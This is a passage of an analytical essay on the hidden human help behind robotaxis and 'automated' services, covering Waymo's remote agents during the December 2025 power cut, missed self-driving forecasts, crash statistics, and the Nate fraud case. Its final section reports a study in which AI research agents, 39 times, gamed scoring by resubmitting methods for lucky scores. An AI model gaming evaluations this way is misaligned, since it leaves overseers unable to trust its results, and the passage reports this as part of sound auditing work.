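The intervention rate sets the cost because it limits how many cars one person can support. If a car needs three minutes of help in each hour, one helper can serve at most 20 cars, and fewer in practice because of the cushion.

The table uses an invented cost of $24 an hour for either a driver or a helper, and an average speed of 15 miles per hour.

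| Staffing | Most 30-second answers each car could get | Cost per car per hour | Cost per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver in every car | Not applicable | $24.00 | $1.60 |
| One helper per 3 cars | One every 1.5 minutes | $8.00 | 53 cents |
| One helper per 20 cars | One every 10 minutes | $1.20 | 8 cents |
| One helper per 40 cars | One every 20 minutes | $0.60 | 4 cents |

Actual wages would change the dollar figures but not the pattern. The cost of help per car, as a share of a driver's cost, is the ratio of the helper's hourly cost to the driver's, divided by the number of cars each helper supports. A helper who costs twice as much as a driver and supports 20 cars adds only a tenth of a driver's cost to each car.

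In this example, going from 3 cars per helper to 20 saves 45 cents a mile, while going from 20 to 40 saves only another 4 cents. Waymo had about 43 vehicles for each agent on duty in February 2026, or an estimated 23 excluding parked vehicles, and Cruise had claimed 15 to 20 vehicles per assistant. At ratios like these, remote help is a small part of total costs, which supports Vogt's view that Cruise had little money to save by reducing it further. A service that needed one helper for every 3 cars would be in a much weaker financial position, since it would also have to pay for depots, cleaning and repairs.

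The same figures show why a company is likely to run short in an emergency. Keeping one helper for every 3 cars all year, to be ready for a few bad evenings, would cost those 45 cents on every mile. Even then, two thirds of the cars would have to wait if they all needed help at once. A conventional taxi fleet pays for a driver in every car, so no taxi has to wait for another taxi's driver to become free.

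### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, explains that a car may also ask a remote agent to confirm that it should go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests for confirmation came in a "concentrated spike" and a backlog built up.

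According to Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, some traffic signals were out by noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., the number of requests rose well above normal and the answers slowed. Unlike most of Waymo's requests, this kind of confirmation makes the car wait for an answer, so some cars stood at the junctions. Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped abruptly with their hazard lights blinking, and others that stopped in the middle of a junction, forcing traffic to swerve around them.

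Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or calling them back to the depot. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself.

Some accounts mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, nearly twice as many as were there. The count also includes stops in ordinary congestion, so not every stop was at a dark signal. Even if all of them had been, there would have been fewer than 23 long stops for every hundred crossings. The software mostly handled the dark signals, but the exceptions were enough to block streets.

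*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that agency staff found 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo stopped it. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew heading to a working fire near Grant Avenue, and a city transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

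Waymo's telephone line for emergency crews also ran short of people. Dispatchers called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. This had happened before, in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls without an effective response until the mayor texted the company.

The city's records also cast some doubt on Waymo's timeline. A Waymo was in the way when the first firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 p.m., though that may have had nothing to do with traffic lights. Calls to the hotline began at around 3 p.m., two hours before the surge that Waymo describes. The reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. The suspension stopped new rides but didn't remove the hundreds of cars already on the road, and The Voice of San Francisco quotes a Waymo manager as saying the company let trips in progress finish.

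### Too few people, or a badly managed queue

Waymo's account of a backlog is more convincing than the early suspicion that the mobile network was at fault, because the admission is embarrassing and fits a fleet that coped for hours before it stalled. One of the early reports, Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), noted that the power cut had knocked out cellular service as well as traffic signals. A car that cannot reach an agent cannot get help, even when agents are free.

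The number of crossings may not explain the backlog by itself. Suppose half of the 7,000 crossings took place in the busiest hour, and an agent had to spend 30 seconds approving each one. That would have kept about 29 agents busy for the whole hour, and Waymo had about 70 on duty across all its centres two months later. That many agents should have kept up, unless the answers took much longer than 30 seconds or most of the agents were busy with other requests and other cities.

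Before Waymo published its explanation, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested another possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He writes that companies in the industry often have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many to answer, which can make delays spiral. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who answers the second car in a line can't get it moving until someone has freed the first, so a system that treats every car as a separate case wastes some of its agents' time.

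Waymo's later changes suggest that he was at least partly right. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, the company told a hearing in March 2026 that it had created a form of triage for operational problems and could bring in more remote staff when demand rose. It would not tell the city's supervisors how many staff it could add or its ratio of operators to cars.

### The jams of 4 July

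On 4 July 2026 more than 100,000 people came to watch fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge, and dozens of Waymos got stuck in the traffic around the Presidio, a park at the southern end of the bridge. According to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), more than 30 of them blocked the show's only parking area for hours. In a letter to the state, the mayor blamed cars immobilised in traffic lanes for "ultimately bringing traffic to a standstill".

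The evidence does not establish that this was a second shortage of remote help. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that Waymo instead attributed the disruption to severe congestion, crowds and unplanned road closures. Some cars drove off when the traffic cleared. Others ran out of charge while idling, which remote agents could not fix, and crews had to tow them.

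The strongest argument that remote help ran short comes from Koopman, in ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). He points out that a car without communications cannot get help, and that Waymo has only a few dozen assistants, so if 100 cars get stuck together "there aren't enough people to all get unstuck at the same time". Many people nearby lost mobile service that night. But Koopman was describing how such a fleet can fail, and he did not have Waymo's records from that night.

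Other causes clearly contributed. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reports Uber's figures, which show that 66 per cent of its own drivers in the Presidio were travelling at 10 miles per hour or less by 9 p.m., so traffic was slow for human drivers too. Uber blamed Waymo for obstructing key roads, but it competes with Waymo for passengers. Even Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, who wanted the state to consider banning Waymos during major events, called them one part of a "stew of bad things".

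Congestion and flat batteries probably stranded the cars, which made the congestion worse, and a lack of remote help may have contributed. Waymo could settle the last point by releasing the number of requests for remote help and the response times for that evening. People at the scene may also have lacked ways to help. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), the mayor cited reports that the manual overrides, which are meant to let emergency crews move a car, had not worked as designed.

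### Judging a fleet by its worst hour

All of Waymo's cars run similar software, so if one needs help in a situation, the others probably will too. A power cut puts hundreds of them in such a situation within minutes. Anyone judging such a system should therefore ask how it behaves when many cars need help at once. The average intervention rate doesn't show this, because a fleet with a low rate for the year can still block an ambulance on an evening when many cars request help together.

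The most useful detail is what a car does while it waits for help. If it can pull out of the traffic, a shortage of helpers mainly means the company loses some rides. If it stops in a lane, the burden falls on other people. Smith argues that a system that simply pauses in a live lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4. Two other useful details are how quickly the company can add staff and whether emergency crews can reach a person. Since July 2026, a California law has required companies to connect those crews to a person within 30 seconds.

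Waymo reasonably replies that each such event leads to a fix that removes the need for cars to ask. It introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was small. After the power cut, it built a way to mark an area as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so they send fewer requests about dark signals. It also set up an alert for sudden rises in those requests. In the second queueing example above, a change that made cars ask once an hour instead of every five minutes would help as much as hiring about a hundred more helpers, and it would reach the whole fleet at once.

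The reply works best for problems that recur in the same form. A fix for dark signals did not help on 4 July, when the problems were crowds, closures and batteries. The reply also removes a human check, so the car has to be right more often by itself. Waymo can cite 7,000 crossings as evidence that the car is usually right, but remote agents had approved an unknown share of them.

San Francisco's transportation agency (SFMTA) has asked the state to require driverless car companies to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and to test those plans with local agencies. The tests would include tabletop exercises and, if an agency requests them, exercises on the road.

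## How far hidden help explains the missed dates

Hidden human help offers a simple explanation for the missed dates. Forecasters extrapolated from demonstrations in which cars drove well with human help that nobody counted. Removing that help turned out to be the slow part of the work, so the dates slipped.

Each of these steps needs its own evidence. It also helps to ask separately why a forecaster named such an early year and why the work took so long, because the same cause may not explain both.

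### What forecasters extrapolated from

A California DMV memo gives the clearest record of one forecaster's reasoning. In January 2021, Elon Musk told investors he was "highly confident" that a Tesla would drive itself more reliably than a person that year. In March, DMV officials asked CJ Moore, a director of software for Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system, about this claim. Engadget's *Tesla told the California DMV Elon Musk exaggerated Full Self-Driving timeline* quotes the memo, in which Tesla indicated that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement". Tesla could not say whether its cars would improve fast enough to reach Level 5 by the end of the year. They were then at Level 2, and to reach higher levels they would have to drive something like 1 or 2 million miles per driver interaction.

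So Musk was extrapolating from a trend, not from a demonstration. If the trend was in miles per driver interaction, the measure the memo uses, then Tesla was already counting the human help. Musk's mistake was to expect the trend to close an enormous remaining gap within months.

Andrej Karpathy's experience fits the argument better. Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had taken a "perfect" demonstration ride in a Waymo in about 2014. He had thought the technology was very close, "and then it still took a long time". He now describes progress as a "march of nines", in which going from 90 per cent reliability to 99 takes about as much work as going from 99 to 99.9. By his rough estimate, Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there.

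That is about two years for each tenfold improvement. Suppose a car needs its driver once every 100 miles. Getting to once every million miles would take four more tenfold improvements, or seven to ten years at Karpathy's pace. A forecaster who has just watched the car improve tenfold can easily think it is nearly finished.

A perfect ride is weak evidence even when nobody helps the car. Driving 20 miles without a failure shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the car fails less often than about once every 7 miles. Karpathy's ride could therefore have misled him without any hidden help.

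The reasoning behind most other forecasts is not on record, so although there is good evidence that Musk extrapolated in 2021, there is little for anyone else. *Autonomy 2.0* (Jain, Del Pero and colleagues, 2021) cites two predictions that self-driving cars would arrive within five years, one by Google's co-founder Sergey Brin in 2012 and one by Ford's autonomy team in 2016. Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, said in 2015 that they were four years away.

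### The Tesla film of 2016

The best-documented demonstration that used uncounted human help is a film Tesla released in 2016. Its caption said of the person in the driver's seat, "He is not doing anything. The car is driving itself" (Boing Boing, 2023). Musk promoted the film with the words "no human input at all".

In July 2022 Ashok Elluswamy, the director of Autopilot software, testified about the film in a lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash. KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* reports that the team had used 3D mapping on a predetermined route from Menlo Park to Palo Alto. Drivers had taken control during test runs, and a car had hit a fence while the team was trying to show that it could park with nobody inside. According to Fortune (2023), Tesla and Musk had mentioned none of these problems in the film or in public. Elluswamy defended the film as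 a demonstration of what Tesla could build, not what customers could already buy.

The reported interventions happened in test runs, so the caption may have been true of the filmed drive. It was still misleading, because viewers saw one success and none of the failures, and did not know the team had mapped the route beforehand.

But the people who made the film knew all this. Musk had also been naming dates since 2013, so the film cannot explain his early forecasts. Most of the famous forecasts came from executives, who could find out how much help their own cars needed. Hidden help better explains why investors, journalists and customers believed the dates than why executives named them.

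A forecaster could also avoid most of the error without knowing about the hidden human help. Brooks, for example, says he based his more cautious dates on how quickly research ideas, hype and large deployments usually move, after watching AI and robotics professionally for 42 years.

### Removing the safety driver but keeping the remote staff

Removing the safety driver took years. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, about six years after Karpathy's ride. Tesla first removed the safety monitors from some of its robotaxis in January 2026, more than nine years after its film.

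This evidence supports the argument less than it seems to. A company can remove the safety driver once the software fails rarely enough, so "removing the help was slow" partly means that the software took years to become good enough. Hidden help does explain why outsiders underestimated the remaining work, because they saw the smooth drives but not the takeovers.

Remote help is different because Waymo, Tesla and Zoox all launched with remote staff on call and still have them. The companies did not wait until their cars needed no remote help, so such a wait cannot explain why their services were late. A Tesla robotaxi with remote staff would have met the weaker of Musk's forecasts for 2020, but Tesla had no robotaxis until 2025.

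Remote help is therefore a much better explanation for why the product differs from the promise than for why it was late. People expected cars that needed no human help, but they got a taxi service with staff on call. Remote help could have slowed growth after launch if each car had needed a lot of it, but one worker for every 20 or more cars adds little cost on an ordinary day.

Some companies disclosed the help. Interiano writes that Aurora has publicly discussed remote assistance since 2019 and covers it in its published safety assessments, so Brooks goes too far when he writes of humans in the loop "that the companies never disclose". Still, Aurora's disclosure came after most of the famous forecasts, and the company has yet to say how often its trucks get help. A careful forecaster in 2020 could have learned that remote assistance existed, but not how much of it the vehicles needed.

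### Rare situations and the burden of proof

The main rival explanation is that driverless cars could not handle rare situations. Jain and colleagues accept that the usual systems of 2021 could drive well under regular conditions, but say they had trouble with the "long tail" of road closures, accidents and people breaking the rules. Engineers see few examples of these because most driving is uneventful. They estimate that observing the long tail would take hundreds of millions of miles of recorded driving, when public datasets of human driving had a few thousand.

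Drago Anguelov, a Waymo vice-president, described the same problem in a 2021 talk. He said that making machine learning robust where there are almost no examples was "still an open research problem".

A small gap in a system's experience can cause a failure. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, an engineer who had advised the federal safety regulator, describes how a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. The car's software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of a normal bus, and had rejected laser sensor readings that located the bus correctly.

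Rare situations could explain almost all the missed dates, because every company faced them and they would have slowed the work even if every demonstration had been honest. Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes in 2026 suggests that rare situations still matter. Nobody has measured how many years of delay they caused.

Proving that the cars are safe is a separate problem, and it takes many miles of driving. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, collected crash data for human drivers in the cities where Waymo operated. Away from freeways, 4,895 drivers were involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. A fleet with no fatal crashes would have to drive about 136 million miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was lower than the human rate. Waymo's driverless cars passed that distance in 2025.

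But companies did not wait for that kind of proof. In 2020, the year Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix, its cars drove only 74,000 driverless miles there. Waymo says that before each release it judges whether the system is safe enough through a separate internal process that uses other evidence. The burden of proof probably explains the slow expansion after 2020 better than it explains the late start.

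### Two crashes and many closures

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver at the wheel was looking at a phone, so the human help failed along with the software. In October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged her and probably injured her further. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programmes.

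Cruise made matters worse by not fully reporting its crash to the federal regulator, and it later accepted a consent order over the omission. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and disbanded it in December 2024.

The crashes can help explain only the deadlines missed after they happened. Brin's five years and Musk's deadline for "complete autonomy" both ended in 2017, before the Uber crash. The Uber crash could have contributed to misses between 2018 and 2021, although Waymo opened its Phoenix service in that period. The Cruise crash came too late to explain any date before the end of 2023, but it did end the plans of one of the two leading American services.

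Closures have the same problem with timing. In 2021, Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora and Lyft sold its unit to Toyota. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had backed, closed in 2022, after Ford's five years had run out. Apple and several smaller companies also gave up. Investors usually stopped paying because the product was late and profits looked distant, so lack of money was often a result of the delay. Once a company closed, though, its remaining forecasts could not come true.

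Waymo is a useful comparison because it had the backing of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In 2018 it announced deals for up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans and up to 20,000 Jaguars, but in August 2025 its fleet still had only about 2,000 vehicles, so a shortage of cars to buy was not what held it back. The high cost of running each car may have helped keep the fleet small, as Karpathy believes, but it would not explain why the first service started late.

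### Reasons to promise early

Executives had reasons to name early dates whatever their engineers thought. A forecast of a million robotaxis next year can attract investors, customers and staff, and a company that gives a later date than its rival looks as if it is behind.

The 2021 memo shows that what Musk said in public differed from what Tesla's engineers told a regulator. *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (Los Angeles Times, 2021) quotes the memo's summary of engineer CJ Moore's view: "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ". This is strong evidence that better information was available inside the company.

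It is weaker evidence about motive. Musk may have believed his forecasts, and incentives can influence a sincere optimist by rewarding his optimism. He also lost credibility each time he missed a date, which a purely calculating forecaster would have wanted to avoid. And incentives can explain why he named an early date, but not why the car took until 2025 or 2026 to carry passengers without a driver.

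### Hand-written rules

In a 2021 paper whose title asks why self-driving is always five years away, engineers from Lyft's self-driving unit argued instead that people had to do too much of the development work by hand.

Jain and colleagues describe the usual system of the time, which they call "Autonomy 1.0". Neural networks recognised objects and predicted how they would move. A planner then chose the car's path by minimising a cost function, a formula with terms written by experts for factors such as comfort, distance from other vehicles and traffic rules. When the car met a new kind of situation, engineers added terms and rebalanced the weights. Moving to a new city could take person-years of retuning.

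Testing was slow too. Safety drivers took over when the car made a mistake, engineers changed the formula, and days or weeks passed before they could try it on the road. Replaying old recordings was a poor substitute because the other cars in a recording do not react. If the new software drives more slowly than the old, a recorded car behind will seem to crash into it. Expensive sensors also limited how many cars a company could afford to test.

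The paper proposed "Autonomy 2.0", in which the planner would learn from recordings of human drivers and train in a simulator that was also learned from real traffic. Ordinary cars with cheap sensors would collect the data.

If Jain and colleagues' diagnosis is right, hidden human work helps explain the missed dates, but the help that delayed driverless cars came mostly from engineering offices rather than remote centres. Engineers prepared the cars by writing rules and retuning them for each city, and people outside the companies saw little of this work. This version of the hidden-help argument best answers the objection about launches, because companies had to finish much of the work before they could launch.

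Events since 2021 only partly support the paper. The industry has moved towards learned planners, but Xiaomi's engineers still used a rule-based module to remove unworkable manoeuvres in November 2026. Waymo built by far the largest American service with costly sensors, which the paper had treated as a limit on fleet size. Tesla, which relies on cameras and data from customers' cars, is closer to the paper's approach, but its service came later and is smaller. The paper did not predict that a company with enough money could grow before making its cars cheap. But outsiders cannot tell how much of Waymo's planner now learns from data, so Waymo's success does not show that the older hand-written methods would have been enough.

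### Waymo's growth

Driverless cars came into wider use despite their late start. Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin grew as follows.

| Period | Driverless miles in the four areas |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.3 million |
| 2022 | 0.5 million |
| 2023 | 9 million |
| 2024 | 40 million |
| 2025 | about 121 million |
| January to June 2026 | about 92 million |

The figures up to 2024 come from Teoh and colleagues, and the later ones are differences between Waymo's running totals. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insurance, gives the total for the end of 2025. All the figures rely on mileage that Waymo itself reports.

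In 2022, after eight years of good demonstrations, one company drove only half a million driverless miles. A sceptic's forecast extrapolated from that record would have been as wrong as Musk's forecasts, but too pessimistic, because the company's annual mileage grew about 76-fold within two years.

### Waymo's safety record

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles, including miles in Atlanta. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of the 58 expected at the human rate. It also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury and 93 per cent fewer that injured a pedestrian. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

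Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that federal rules require. It builds the human benchmark from police records and traffic volumes in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its researchers used the same method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covered 56.7 million miles.

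Waymo assumes that people do not report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, and it raises the human crash rate to match. Its own rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which is 82 per cent lower than the adjusted human rate of 3.77. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74 per cent, so Waymo's rate would still be well below the human rate even if people reported every injury crash.

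The best outside check comes from Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body. They collected 977 reported incidents involving Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024, and removed those that were not crashes, were not on public roads or happened while a person was driving. For each of the remaining 736, they read the description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. This avoids guessing how many crashes human drivers leave unreported.

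Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with an uncertainty range of 60 to 75 per cent. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one, but Waymo's figure there is based on two crashes.

The choice of benchmark makes a large difference in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark is 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and for its heavy use of the busiest streets, whereas the IIHS researchers compared Waymo with human drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo has 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers by its own method and about 76 per cent fewer by the IIHS method.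 The years and definitions also differ, but both comparisons favour Waymo.

Other methods support the same conclusion. The insurance paper summarises a study of liability claims, in which Waymo took part, that found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of using company mileage. It cannot show how often the cars crash, but its results are consistent with the large fall in junction crashes that Waymo reports.

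These checks are not fully independent. The IIHS study relies on Waymo's mileage and on descriptions that the companies wrote. About half the Waymo cars in the crashes it studied had nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. The comparison group includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the cars have done better than drivers as a whole, but not necessarily better than careful ones. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says the cars are safer "on a limited scale". The figures do not cover freeways, snow or other companies, most of which do not publish enough mileage to calculate a rate.

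Most of the credit for Waymo's record of avoiding collisions should go to its software. Remote agents take seconds to answer, which is too slow to brake for a pedestrian, so the software must do nearly all the last-moment avoidance. Agents may prevent some crashes earlier by guiding a car out of a confusing situation, so the record reflects the whole service, including its staff and the restricted conditions in which it operates.

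The IIHS data also contradict a sceptical claim by Cummings, who wrote in IEEE Spectrum in 2023 that self-driving cars seemed to have about twice the human rate of rear-end collisions. Waymo's rate for such crashes in those data was 70 per cent lower than the human rate. Cummings was more accurate in warning that stopped cars could block streets when they lost contact with remote staff. During the power cut of December 2025, a shortage of answers from remote staff left cars badly blocking streets.

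### The causes compared

Rare situations and the work of engineering for them best explain why driverless cars took so long. Overconfident extrapolation, encouraged by incentives, best explains why the forecast dates were so early, and hidden human help made those dates easier to believe.

| Cause | Forecasts it fits | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating a trend too far | Musk's date of 2021, and probably his other "this year" and "next year" dates | Strong for 2021, moderate for the rest |
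| Uncounted help in demonstrations | Public belief in Tesla's dates after the 2016 film | Strong that Tesla left the help out, weak that this set the dates |
| Remote help | Promises of cars that need nobody | Strong for the difference in the product, weak for the delay |
| Rare situations | Nearly all the missed dates | Strong, though nobody has measured the years lost |
| Burden of proving safety | Forecasts of fast expansion after 2020 | Moderate |
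| Uber crash, 2018 | Some dates from 2018 to 2021, mainly Uber's own | Moderate for Uber, weak for others |
| Cruise crash, 2023 | Cruise's plans after October 2023 | Strong for Cruise, none for earlier dates |
| Money and closures | Later dates of companies that closed | Weak as an original cause |
| Incentives to promise early | Musk's repeated dates, and probably other executives' | Moderate, since motives are hard to establish |
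| Hand-written rules and slow testing | Industry dates from about 2017 to 2021 | Moderate, mostly from engineers who favoured another method |

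## Judging a claim that an AI agent worked alone

A robotaxi passenger can see that the driver's seat is empty, but a customer of an online service sees only a booking or a receipt and cannot tell whether software or a person produced it. Some companies sold such services as automatic years before AI agents could run them, and court and company documents show some of the work their staff did.

### Three services and their staff

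Nate was an American shopping app that was supposed to complete a purchase on any retailer's website after a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that it worked "without human intervention". In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged him with fraud. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, the app's automation rate was "effectively zero", and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. Saniger allegedly told employees to keep the rate secret and restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it.

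Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's review of the case, adds that he allegedly quoted success rates of 93 to 97 per cent and gave investors' orders priority so that they would go smoothly. If so, investors who tried the app saw better service than other customers did. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also brought a civil case. According to its notice, *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger*, he raised over $42 million. These are all allegations. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and neither case had reached trial by June 2026.

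Google was more open about Duplex, a system that telephones restaurants to book tables. When Google introduced Duplex in 2018, it wrote that the system completed most of its tasks without human involvement and passed the rest to an operator. A year later Google told the New York Times that about 25 per cent of calls began with a person and that 15 per cent needed a person to intervene, according to Engadget's *Many Google Duplex calls are from real people instead of AI* (2019). "Most" was accurate, because 60 per cent of calls had no human help if the 15 per cent refers to all calls, and about 64 per cent had none if it refers only to calls that the software began.

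In the newspaper's own test, people completed three of the four successful bookings, but four is a very small sample. If people took part in 40 per cent of calls, at least three of any four would involve a person about 18 per cent of the time. Some calls also went to people for reasons unrelated to how well the software could converse. Android Authority (2019) lists several, including a customer's name that looked like a prank and a restaurant inside a hotel.

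Amazon's Just Walk Out lets shoppers take goods and leave, while cameras and sensors work out the bill. In 2024 an anonymous source told The Information, a technology news site, that the system needed as many as 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales. Amazon told Scientific American that far fewer workers annotated shopping data than the reports suggested, but said it could not disclose numbers. Amazon (2024) also published a denial, saying that staff label data to improve the software and do not watch live video to produce receipts.

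In Tubaro and colleagues' terms for hidden labour, Amazon described its staff as trainers and denied that they were imitators. This did not rule out that they were also verifiers, who might check doubtful purchases from recordings before a receipt went out. The source's figure and Amazon's denial of live viewing could therefore both be true, though Amazon also disputes the figure.

### When an omission becomes fraud

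All three services depended on people more than a customer would guess, but only Nate led to a fraud case. Google disclosed its operators at launch and later gave a rate. Amazon acknowledged its reviewers but withheld the number. Saniger, Nate's founder, allegedly gave investors a specific rate that he knew was false, and they invested partly because of it. A knowingly false claim that investors rely on is different from a headline that leaves out the call centre.

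Secrecy alone is weak evidence that a company has overstated its automation. Saniger allegedly called his automation data a trade secret, but Waymo and Tesla also cite confidentiality when they decline to publish how often staff help their cars. Prosecutors accuse Saniger of hiding his true automation rate while advertising a false one.

The law also gives companies a reason to avoid specific claims that readers could check. The law firm Quinn Emanuel advises them to be especially careful with concrete, verifiable metrics, because those are the easiest to prove false. Musk's vaguer promises about self-driving survived a first legal challenge because they were treated as "corporate puffery". Earlier SEC cases over exaggerated AI claims ended in settlements, including penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 for two investment advisers in 2024, so courts have yet to decide how far the liability extends.

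### The records behind a claim

To judge a claim about a driverless car, a reader needs to know what the company claimed, in what domain, after what preparation and with what live help. For an AI agent, the wording of the task mostly establishes the claim and the domain, and preparation means building the tools and the checks. The reader also needs to ask how the published attempt was selected, because an agent can attempt a task a hundred times and its owner can publish the best attempt.

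| Question | Records that would answer it | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose and worded the task? | The full prompt, its date and a list of the other tasks people tried | A prompt that already contains the main idea |
| Who built the tools and checks? | The harness, the tests and the hours people spent on them | Tests that people wrote for this one task |
| Who stepped in during the run? | A timed log of messages, approvals and restarts, with hours of human time | Advice that people gave between runs |
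| Who picked the run and repaired the result? | The number of attempts, the rule for choosing one, and the agent's raw output beside the published version | Corrections that the owner describes as formatting |

Not all human help counts against the agent. A human programmer also gets tasks from a manager, uses tests that colleagues wrote and has someone review the code. As with driverless cars, help counts against the agent if the agent would have failed without it where a competent professional would have coped. Setting a goal clearly doesn't count against the agent, but telling it which method to use after three failed runs does.

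Even when nobody intervenes, the harness can change the result a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on one test with a standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### Agents that did alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of this research. They picked ten known failures and asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to train each one out of a small model. One of the failures was sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's false belief.

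Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote the code. A second AI system checked the code against the rules. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the model. The agents could read one another's results on a shared forum. They continued for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

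On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The agents then tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. With shares of 0.4 and 0.1 on two benchmarks, the geometric mean is 0.2, below the ordinary average of 0.25. A method that improved one benchmark and left another unchanged would score zero, so the agents could not succeed by improving only the easy benchmarks.

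For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The researchers collected 30 ideas for seven of the failures from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Before the runs began, people chose the failures, selected and validated the benchmarks, set the rules and built the harness. During a run, no human took part in the loop of proposing, checking and scoring. The claim that agents worked alone is therefore fair for the search, but people had already turned a vague worry about sycophancy into a number a program could compute.

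Selection also affects the comparison between the agent and people. The best agent method was the best of about 150 scored attempts, while each failure had only about four human ideas, and the people who proposed them could not revise them after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the results as a direct comparison. They handle the risk of a lucky winner better than most, because they tested the chosen methods on simulated conversations that were not used to choose them. The methods still did better than the untrained models on nearly every failure.

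They also excluded 39 of the 1,601 attempts for cheating. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance.

The most useful part of the study for an auditor is its test of whether human direction helped. The researchers compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. An auditor can rerun a task without the human help to see whether it made a difference, which a log of human messages can't show because it records only that help occurred.

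Cost may also change how the work is done. Running five agents for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each costs about $960, excluding the graphics chips. A researcher paid $150 an hour for eight hours costs $1,200 and produces one idea that someone else still has to test.

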